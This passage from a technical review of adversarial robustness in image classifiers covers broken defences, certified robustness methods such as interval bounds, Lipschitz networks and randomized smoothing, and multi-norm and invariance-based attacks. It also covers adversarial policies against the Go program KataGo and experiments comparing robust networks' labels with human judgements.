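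The final network still did better than an ordinary network, but far worse than an adversarially trained one. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models with the highest reported scores because the models' inventors had not released them. Those scores also came from AutoAttack, which had overestimated the smaller network's accuracy by about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

The result is also a clear counterexample to the hypothesis about interpretability, because the network's gradients resembled the objects they were meant to produce, yet the network had little robustness. Zhang's group point to an earlier purification defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients and little robustness. We therefore can't infer that a network is robust from gradients that make sense to people.

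### What survived, and how to test new designs

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied in 2018, the two that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training. One was the method from Mądry's group, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The other trained on adversarial examples made for an earlier network and kept 15% accuracy when alterations were limited to about half the usual size.

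Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences they attacked from leading conferences, to cover a range of ideas, and reported on every one. Their success against all thirteen is therefore a reason to doubt claims that new defences work. It doesn't prove that the underlying ideas are useless, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions might improve robustness.

By late 2024, Zhang and colleagues listed three defenses that had lasted: adversarial training, mathematical certification, and a method that averages predictions over many noisy copies of an image. They had hoped the multi-resolution ensemble would be a fourth. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all still used adversarial training.

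A design that does well against AutoAttack may still be fragile. Tramèr's group completely broke two defences on which AutoAttack only partly succeeded. One safeguard is to test the attack first on a network known to be vulnerable. Zhang's group did this by replacing the last layer of the defended network and retraining it so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find one every time. The attack used in the original evaluation of the multi-resolution ensemble found one for only 60% of images, so its failures on the unmodified network were not good evidence of robustness.

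Attacks need checking as well. The first version of Zhang's re-evaluation applied the perturbation limit separately at each stage of the attack, so the total change could be up to ten times the limit. Fort found the mistake. The figures above come from the corrected version, for which the researchers saved the altered images and used a separate program to measure the defence's accuracy on them.

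## Can a classifier be proved free of adversarial examples around an input?

Some classifiers can be proved to keep the same answer for a particular input under every perturbation within a stated budget, including perturbations nobody has tried. Such a proof is called a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

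Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a cat as a dog, a certificate guarantees only that the network will label every nearby image as a dog too. Each certificate covers only one input, one norm and one radius, and it doesn't show whether the true class changes within that radius.

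A classifier can be robust even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify because a formula gives the distance from any input to its boundary, but it may not be robust, since those distances can be tiny.

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. A complete verifier either proves that an input is safe or finds an adversarial example. Because this can take exponentially long, researchers also use incomplete verifiers, which are faster but sometimes give no answer.

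### Passing ranges through a network

The simplest verifier uses interval bound propagation. It passes a range of possible values through the network in place of a single image, and checks whether the correct class always has the highest score. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer that computes weighted sums. If the inputs have centres μ and radii r, the outputs have

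μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. To apply the rule that replaces negative values with zero, the verifier applies it to both ends of each range.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),  score = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂.

A positive score means class A. Both inputs are 0.5, so the score is 0.3. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

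1. Each input ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. So does x₂ − x₁.
3. After negative values become zero, h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 0.2.
4. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

This bound is negative, so the verifier can't certify the input, even though the input is safe because the true score never falls below 0.1. The units can't both reach 0.2 at once, since h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger and h₂ only when x₂ is larger. Interval bounds ignore this dependence, so in this example the verifier can prove safety only for changes below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15. In a deep network, the overestimate can grow from layer to layer.

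### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is never above the straight line that joins its two end values, 0.5z + 0.1. Using this line for both units gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2.

The inputs cancel, so the score is at least 0.1 and the verifier can certify the input.

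In larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose as well. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero, and even plain intervals show that the score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The other case works the same way. When the bounds can't settle a case, the verifier splits it again on another unit. With 50 units that could be on or off, there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵, unless good bounds rule most out early.

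Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran a leading verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Checking the CIFAR-10 networks from two training methods took 1,311 and 1,585 hours. With a 100-second limit, it took 208 and 227 hours, and the comparison between methods came out the same.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Verifiers fail on nearly every image if the network wasn't trained for verification, even if it resists attacks well. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared adversarial training with certified training on the same seven-layer architecture. The certified figures cover the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images.

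| ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, making the network provable cost about five points of accuracy under attack and 23 points of clean accuracy.

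Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst perturbation the attack found, which can't exceed the true worst-case loss. Certified training uses a loss calculated from the verifier's bounds, which can't be less. The best recent methods combine the two. One of the simplest combinations is

(1 − α) · (loss on the attacked image) + α · (loss from the bounds),

where a larger α makes proofs easier but usually lowers clean accuracy.

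De Palma notes that plain intervals have generally worked best in training, even though they are the loosest bounds. The loss from intervals changes relatively smoothly as the weights change, which makes it easier for gradient descent to reduce. Networks trained with tighter bounds can in principle represent more functions, so they seem to do worse because they are harder to optimise.

Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods equally carefully, the original interval method was still among the best at relatively high clean accuracy. They also found that researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings. Choosing them on separate images gave worse results throughout the range of trade-offs, so many published figures are probably too high. Part of the drop may have come from setting aside a fifth of the training images.

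### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Another approach is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L. Suppose class y has the highest score. A perturbation δ can move the whole list of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times as much, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The answer therefore can't change while

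‖δ‖₂ < (F_y(x) − highest other score) / (√2 · L).

If the leading class is ahead by 0.5 and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.35. Calculating it requires only one ordinary run of the network.

A large lead doesn't guarantee robustness unless L is also small. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2, but the lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with L = 1, the certified radius around an image from the same dataset is about 0.24.

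Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is often very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, although together they leave every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they only rotate or reflect their inputs. Each has a constant of 1, so the bound for any number of them is also 1.

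Keeping layers orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation, which limited the size of these networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the computation by rotating the weight matrix slightly at each training step, which keeps it orthogonal, whereas an ordinary step would not. They also replaced convolutions with shifts that move some of the features one position sideways, up or down. They prove that, if the picture's edges wrap around, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Their largest network has two billion parameters.

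This approach doesn't work for standard transformers, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so there is no fixed limit on how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Voting over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method that does not require analysing the network. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs an existing classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to the result of this vote, not to the original classifier.

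Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the winner. As in the theorem about spheres, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16.

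The proof assumes the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. Altering the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. With two classes, the winner loses votes fastest if the boundary is flat and δ points straight at it. Since 99% of the copies are on the winner's side, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the centre of the cloud. The winner keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, and it loses votes no faster with any other classifier that gives the same votes.

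The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a 224 × 224 photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194. The classifier must therefore recognise very noisy images, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images.

A newer approach removes most of the noise with a diffusion model before classifying each copy. Unlike the purification defences described earlier, which also used diffusion models, this approach has a proof that holds even if the denoiser works poorly, although the vote is then less decisive. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that denoising can change an image enough to confuse the classifier. They searched for noise that still caused large errors after denoising, and trained the classifier further on the resulting images.

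### Sampling and statistical confidence

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new copies to count its votes. From this count they calculate a lower limit for pA with 99.9% confidence, and they assume that a single rival class has all the remaining probability. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

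The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ.

With 2019 hardware, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

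Classifying an image without certifying the result is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies of an ImageNet picture. But the method gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the votes may divide so evenly that the classifier often gives no answer, even though the winning class hasn't changed.

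### How much accuracy can researchers certify?

The table shows some of the strongest recent results. Each clean accuracy belongs to the same model as the certified accuracy beside it.

| Images and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Interval training (De Palma) | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Interval training (De Palma) | 55.18% | 35.05% |
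| ImageNet at 64 × 64, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Interval training (De Palma) | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.14 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.14 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
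| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 64% |

The smoothing results come from only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% on ImageNet has a margin of error of about nine points. That is still far above the Lipschitz network's 22.4%, and above the 37% that Cohen's group certified at this radius in 2019. Smoothing benefits from large pretrained models, whereas the Lipschitz network had to learn its features under a strict constraint. The Lipschitz network's certificates need no sampling, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is much higher than smoothing's.

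At 8/255, the certified accuracy of 35.05% is less than half the 73.71% that the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench reaches under attack. But that network is much larger and was trained on far more data. De Palma's adversarially trained network, which had the same architecture as his certified one, reached only 41.62% accuracy under attack, so much of the gap comes from scale. Scale seems to help certified networks too. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which doubling the training data added about five points of certified accuracy.

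RobustBench also lists a network from 2020 with 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 44.73% clean accuracy, so interval-based training has gained about three percentage points of certified accuracy and ten of clean accuracy in six years. De Palma notes that some Lipschitz-based networks do better at this perturbation size.

At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is eight points lower than the accuracy under attack of the adversarially trained network from Ilyas's experiments. Its clean accuracy is almost 16 points lower than that network's. For both norms, then, the gap is larger for clean accuracy.

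### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ budgets

Cohen and colleagues prove that if only the classifier's vote shares are known, the region in which smoothing guarantees the answer is exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R. For any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would fail. A larger guarantee requires more information about the classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives one by using the classifier's Lipschitz constant.

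Changing each of an image's d numbers by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so an ℓ2 ball needs that radius to cover an ℓ∞ budget of ε. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the radius is 0.43, so the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 0.5 also holds for this ℓ∞ budget. That is close to De Palma's 64.43%, though the smoothed classifier has lower clean accuracy.

For a 224 × 224 photograph, covering every change of up to 1/255 per pixel value requires a certified radius of 1.52. Hedayatnia's group certified 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5 and 40% at 2. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 requires a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest radius they report, where certified accuracy was 29%. Cohen's group point out that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, so σ can increase with resolution. But certifying a radius of 6.1 with 100,000 noisy copies would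 require a σ of at least 1.6, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### When the program doesn't match the proof

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and certification programs can contain bugs. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler's group, which found exploitable errors in a published program for certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits as robust within an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share.

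Some errors come from how the program estimates the Lipschitz constant. A common procedure approaches the correct value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate were 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the radius would be about 38% too large. Procedures that approach the value from above avoid this problem.

Low-precision arithmetic, which Hu's group used to train their large networks quickly, is another possible source of error. Their layers drift slightly from exact orthogonality between corrections, so the guarantee holds only if the total numerical error stays small. A sound certifier should add a safety margin for rounding.

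### Smoother functions or different features?

Smoothing is the clearest example of a certificate that doesn't require new features. Voting over noisy copies has the same effect as a Lipschitz constraint, whatever the underlying classifier. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns a particular class to a noisy copy of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

Hedayatnia's comparisons include an ImageNet classifier that was not trained further to handle noise. With a diffusion model in front of it, the vote had 73% clean accuracy and 54% certified accuracy at radius 1. The vote made the function smoother without changing the classifier's learned features. But further training on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% with an unchanged classifier to 57.0% with randomly noised and denoised images, and to 62.8% with the group's harder examples.

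Interval training changes the network's weights, sometimes drastically. Cohen and colleagues quote the developers of an early method based on bounds, who found that many filters and weights became exactly zero. These zeros may make proofs easier partly by reducing the network's capacity, which would also help explain the low clean accuracy.

De Palma tested whether better features would help certified training by also training the network to match the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained one. For perturbations of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Matching an ordinary network instead gave worse results, so the robustness of the matched features mattered. For perturbations of up to 8/255, only clean accuracy clearly improved.

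Robust features therefore help certified training somewhat, but they aren't enough for certification, since verifiers could certify almost none of the adversarially trained network's answers. These experiments suggest that certified training works mainly by making the function smoother and easier to bound, and that changes in the features are secondary. However, they measured accuracy and did not examine which visual patterns the certified networks use.

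## When one kind of adversarial example is removed, do the errors move elsewhere?

Most defences target one kind of change to the input, and defended networks still fail on others. An ordinary network may fail on the same inputs, so these failures alone don't show that the defence moved the errors there. A defence creates a new error only when it makes a network fail on an input that the undefended version gets right. Researchers have found both new errors and old ones that a defence left in place, but many experiments can't distinguish the two because they don't test an undefended network on the same inputs.

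### Attacks the network did not train on

Training a network against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 exposes it only to changes of at most eight levels in each colour value, but an attacker with the standard ℓ2 budget can change one value by half its range. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, and its usual CIFAR-10 budget of 2000/255 is enough to move almost eight colour values across their full range.

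Resistance to attacks bounded in one norm can even rule out resistance to attacks bounded in another. Suppose each input has one large number, which is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and 100 small numbers, each +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. One attacker can change every number by up to 0.5 (an ℓ∞ budget), and another can make changes whose sizes add up to at most 1.5 (an ℓ1 budget). A classifier that uses only the large number resists the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that adds up the small numbers resists the ℓ1 attacker.

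No classifier resists both attackers, because they can turn inputs from different classes into the same input. The ℓ∞ attacker can start from class A, lower the large number to 0.5 and reverse all the small ones. The ℓ1 attacker can start from class B and raise the large number to 0.5.

Photographs may not contain such a sharp conflict, so experiments are needed to answer the question. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types limited the size of the change using the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The others shifted colours, moved pixels slightly, stretched the image elastically, altered its JPEG encoding in two ways, or limited the change using a learned measure of visual similarity.

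Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai's group divided each network's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that specific attack. They averaged these scores over all the attacks. The table shows the top three networks, which share an architecture.

| Attacks used in training | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
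| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Yes | 88.87% | 67.76% |
| ℓ2 only | One million synthetic | 91.79% | 65.44% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | No | 81.45% | 63.54% |

The obvious response is to train on attacks under several norms. A researcher can attack each image under every norm and train on the average or the highest loss, pick a norm at random for each image, or choose at each PGD step whichever norm raises the loss most. The best network in the table was trained on attacks under three norms, but it scored only about two points higher than one trained on ℓ2 attacks alone.

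Scores are much lower when each network is judged only on the attack that lowers its accuracy most. The highest was 3.30%, for a network trained against attacks limited by visual similarity. Since the ResNet-18 used for comparison can't be more than 100% accurate, each of the 16 networks had at least one attack that reduced its accuracy to 3.3% or less, compared with 10% for guessing.

The strongest ℓ∞ attacks in this test changed pixel values by about 25 levels, three times the standard limit, so the right answer may no longer be clear for some images. But the attacks could be resisted to some extent, because a score of 3.30% means that a small network trained for that one attack did about 30 times as well. The gap between average and worst-case results has persisted. On a different set of tests, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points for leading networks in 2026.

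Most of these failures are probably old errors that the defence didn't fix, since ordinary networks are also vulnerable to small shifts in colour and position. But one result suggests that errors moved. When Dai and colleagues trained networks against attacks limited by visual similarity, longer training improved the worst-case score for every type of attack except elastic stretching, for which the score fell.

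More data and larger networks help against a single known attack, but they did not reliably help here. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score. The two larger ResNets generally scored lower than the two smaller ones, perhaps because they fitted the training attack too closely.

### Networks that ignore real changes

A classifier can also fail by responding too little to changes in its input. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true class changes but the classifier's answer doesn't.

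The researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, uses the first few as class scores and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new picture. It looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. On ImageNet, they could give almost any visible content any set of 1,000 class scores, although the network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18.

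This network had ordinary training, so robustness didn't cause the problem. Jacobsen's group blame the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to get the label right but not to use the rest. This explanation is close to the idea of feature compression. To test it, they added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the class. A network trained on these images made almost no errors with the pixel present, but its error rate rose to 57.09% when they removed it.

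They then added a second classifier that tried to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. This pushed information about the class into the scores and reduced the error rate on digits without the pixel, but only to 34.73%.

### How robust training can make this worse

Jacobsen's group allowed changes of any size, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) limited the size in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and found that training for robustness can create errors of this kind.

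A simplified version of their theoretical example has two classes and two numbers per input. The true class depends only on the first number, and is A if that number is negative and B if it is positive. In the data, every A is at (−0.5, −1) and every B is at (0.5, 1), so either number is enough to classify them all. Suppose a benchmark allows each number to change by up to 0.9.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.9, using the original labels | Answer for (0.1, −1), whose true class is B |
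|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first number | 100% | 0% | B |
| Uses the second number | 100% | 100% | A |

The input (0.1, −1) is only 0.6 away from an A, so the benchmark counts A as correct, even though the true class has changed. The classifier that uses the second number gets a perfect score, which could even be certified. The classifier that uses the first number always predicts the true class, but its robust accuracy is zero.

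The budget of 0.9 is too large here, but choosing a better one doesn't always solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with random noise that people can't see. Both are the same ℓ2 distance from the original. A classifier that stays constant over that distance gives the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch, while one trained for a smaller distance may still change its label because of the noise. They prove that finding a measure of distance without this fault is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a measure one could give each input the label of its nearest example.

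### Testing people and networks on altered digits

To see how much this matters in practice, Tramèr's group altered handwritten digits to change how people read them. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then made the digit as much like that image as the limit on the size of the change allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

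The program succeeded for 37% of its images and the researcher for 88% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the limit was 0.3, the program succeeded for 21% and the researcher for 26%. The table shows how often different networks agreed with people's new labels, counting only images whose label had changed.

| Network | Pixel changes up to 0.3 | Pixel changes up to 0.4 |
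|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust classifier | 0% | 8% |

These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the differences are large. The results are also good evidence of new errors, because the undefended network correctly classified many of the images that the robust ones got wrong. The researchers made the images without using any of the networks, so they did not tailor the attack to the robust ones.

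A network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 did no better. It agreed with people on only 63% of the 100 images the program made within that limit. It gave 96 of them their original label, but people gave more than a third a different label. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate's proof is still correct, because it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same.

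Networks adversarially trained with larger budgets assigned the same label as people less often. Even a network trained with a budget of 0.2 matched people's labels less often than the undefended network on changes of 0.3 or more. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but networks trained with large budgets still matched people less often than the undefended network did.

On CIFAR-10, the standard limit on changes is 8/255, or about 0.03, so the effect should be much weaker than on digits. Some effect remains, since attacks on the most robust CIFAR-10 network sometimes change what people see in the image. Tramèr and colleagues also point to defences that train for changes of 32/255, a size at which other researchers have turned one CIFAR-10 class into another.

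Engstrom's group found that two images with nearly the same representation in an adversarially trained network usually look alike. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce the kind of invariance Jacobsen's group found, where very different pictures get the same representation, but it also seems to make the network's final answer less sensitive to some small changes that matter.

### Unusual but natural images

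Some images cause errors even though nobody has adjusted their pixels to fool a network. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 image-text models on such images. The models included ordinary versions of CLIP and six robust versions trained with FARE and TeCoA, two short forms of adversarial training.

One test, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that earlier networks misclassified but that people label correctly about 90% of the time. Another uses photographs of objects with the wrong name attached, such as a cat with a sign that reads "dog". The robust CLIP models were 34.17% accurate on ImageNet-A and 31.6% accurate on the photographs with misleading signs. The ordinary CLIP models were more accurate on both tests, although the two groups had similar accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs.

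These look like new errors, but robustness itself may not be the cause. FARE and TeCoA retrain CLIP on ImageNet alone, so the models may lose some of what CLIP learned from its much more varied training data. This is plausible because FARE and TeCoA also lost accuracy on pictures of cars, while ΔCLIP, which used varied training images, did not. Giving CLIP equally long ordinary training on ImageNet would show how much of the loss comes from the attacks used in retraining.

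Jia's group also did not pair each robust model with its exact ordinary counterpart, so the models they compared may differ in ways other than robustness. SigLIP2, an image-text model without adversarial training, did best overall. The researchers suggest that its more varied training data helped.

Results for other kinds of natural variation are mixed. Robust networks do worse than ordinary ones on foggy photographs, but Mouton's group found that they did much better on blurred and noisy images of tissue. Robust training seems to help when the variation damages the fine detail that ordinary networks rely on, and to hurt when it damages the larger patterns that robust networks use.

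### Opponents that adapt: the case of Go

The board game Go offers an unusually clear record of what happens when a defender fixes a weakness and the attacker tries again. The attacker can only make legal moves and has no perturbation budget, so win rates in Go aren't comparable with the robust accuracy of image classifiers.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

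Researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it learned to get the program to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. The patched program lost 95.7% of these games, even with 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than any person. But the new attacker also beat the original program 97.3% of the time, so the weakness was there before the patch, which only led the researchers to find it.

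KataGo's developers then added positions with these rings to its training. A later version won all 50 test games against the old attacker with only 32 search steps per move. Wang's group trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against this version at 4,096 steps per move, using a slight variation on the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 search steps, even though that version had much more of this training. The attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating a position. Another attacker used rings to win 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even at 65,536 search steps.

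Tseng's group also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. That attacker could also beat every earlier version of KataGo, so, as with the first patch, the training seems to have exposed existing weaknesses rather than created new ones.

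The defences did make attacks harder. One newly trained attacker beat the final program in 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used for the program it attacked.

Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer didn't help much either. A ring attack beat the transformer in 78% of games. People find the different ring attacks about equally easy to counter, and even amateurs can beat the attackers. Tseng and colleagues infer that KataGo never learned a general feature for rings, despite seeing many examples where it needed one. They think it learned to handle particular shapes instead, so an attacker could beat it with each new shape.

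### Where robust networks and people disagree

If adversarial training gave networks the same features that people use, networks should also agree with people on images outside the perturbation budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

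They searched for images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labelling the image a lion, for example, and the other a race car. To keep the images from looking like static, they used an evolutionary algorithm to search over the inputs of an image-generating network. Because the search needed no gradients, gradient masking couldn't affect it. They kept 1,008 images, covering every pair of classifiers and every combination of eight classes.

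Sixty people each labelled 168 of the images by choosing between the two classifiers' answers, and ten people saw each image. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it. The majority choice of the other nine people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people labelled the same way or when people said they were certain.

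The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. The researchers selected every image because two classifiers gave opposite answers, so exactly one of the two agrees with each person's choice. The average over the four classifiers therefore has to be about 50%, however good they are. Reznik and colleagues point out that one classifier could have agreed with people about 86% of the time, with the others doing worse. None did, so the result shows that no classifier agreed with people much more often than the others.

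A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making or selecting the images. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, because the images were chosen to make similar networks disagree. Among the 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with people noticeably more often.

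### When the same change affects people

Other experiments show that people and robust networks respond to some of the same small changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked ordinary and robust versions of a ResNet-50, showed people each altered picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to classify it as one of nine kinds of animal.

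The largest changes had an ℓ2 length of 30, which is about 20 levels per colour value if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph. They were therefore often visible, but random noise of this size doesn't stop people from recognising the animal. Changes made by attacking the ordinary network had almost no effect on people either. When the changes were made by attacking a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

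Viewing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the change, did not steer people's answers. The robust network had learned patterns that affect people's answers, and could add them more efficiently than a simple blend.

If people now see a different animal, a robust network that changes its answer is arguably right. But changes had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on the network. Some smaller changes therefore fooled the network while people still saw the original animal, and these are adversarial examples in the usual sense.

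The two studies are compatible. Gaziv's group started from an image and changed it using the features a robust network relies on to recognize a dog, which people partly share. Reznik's group searched for images that robust networks classify differently from each other, and these differences are bound to involve many of the features that people don't share. Adversarial training also doesn't directly train a network on images this far from its training data.

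Reznik's group tested no ordinary networks on their images, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training created any of these disagreements. But they describe an earlier study of digits and CIFAR-10 that used images ordinary and robust networks classified differently. People's answers tended to match those of the robust networks, which suggests the disagreements are mostly left over from ordinary training. An easy way to check would be to run the ordinary version of each classifier on the same 1,008 images.
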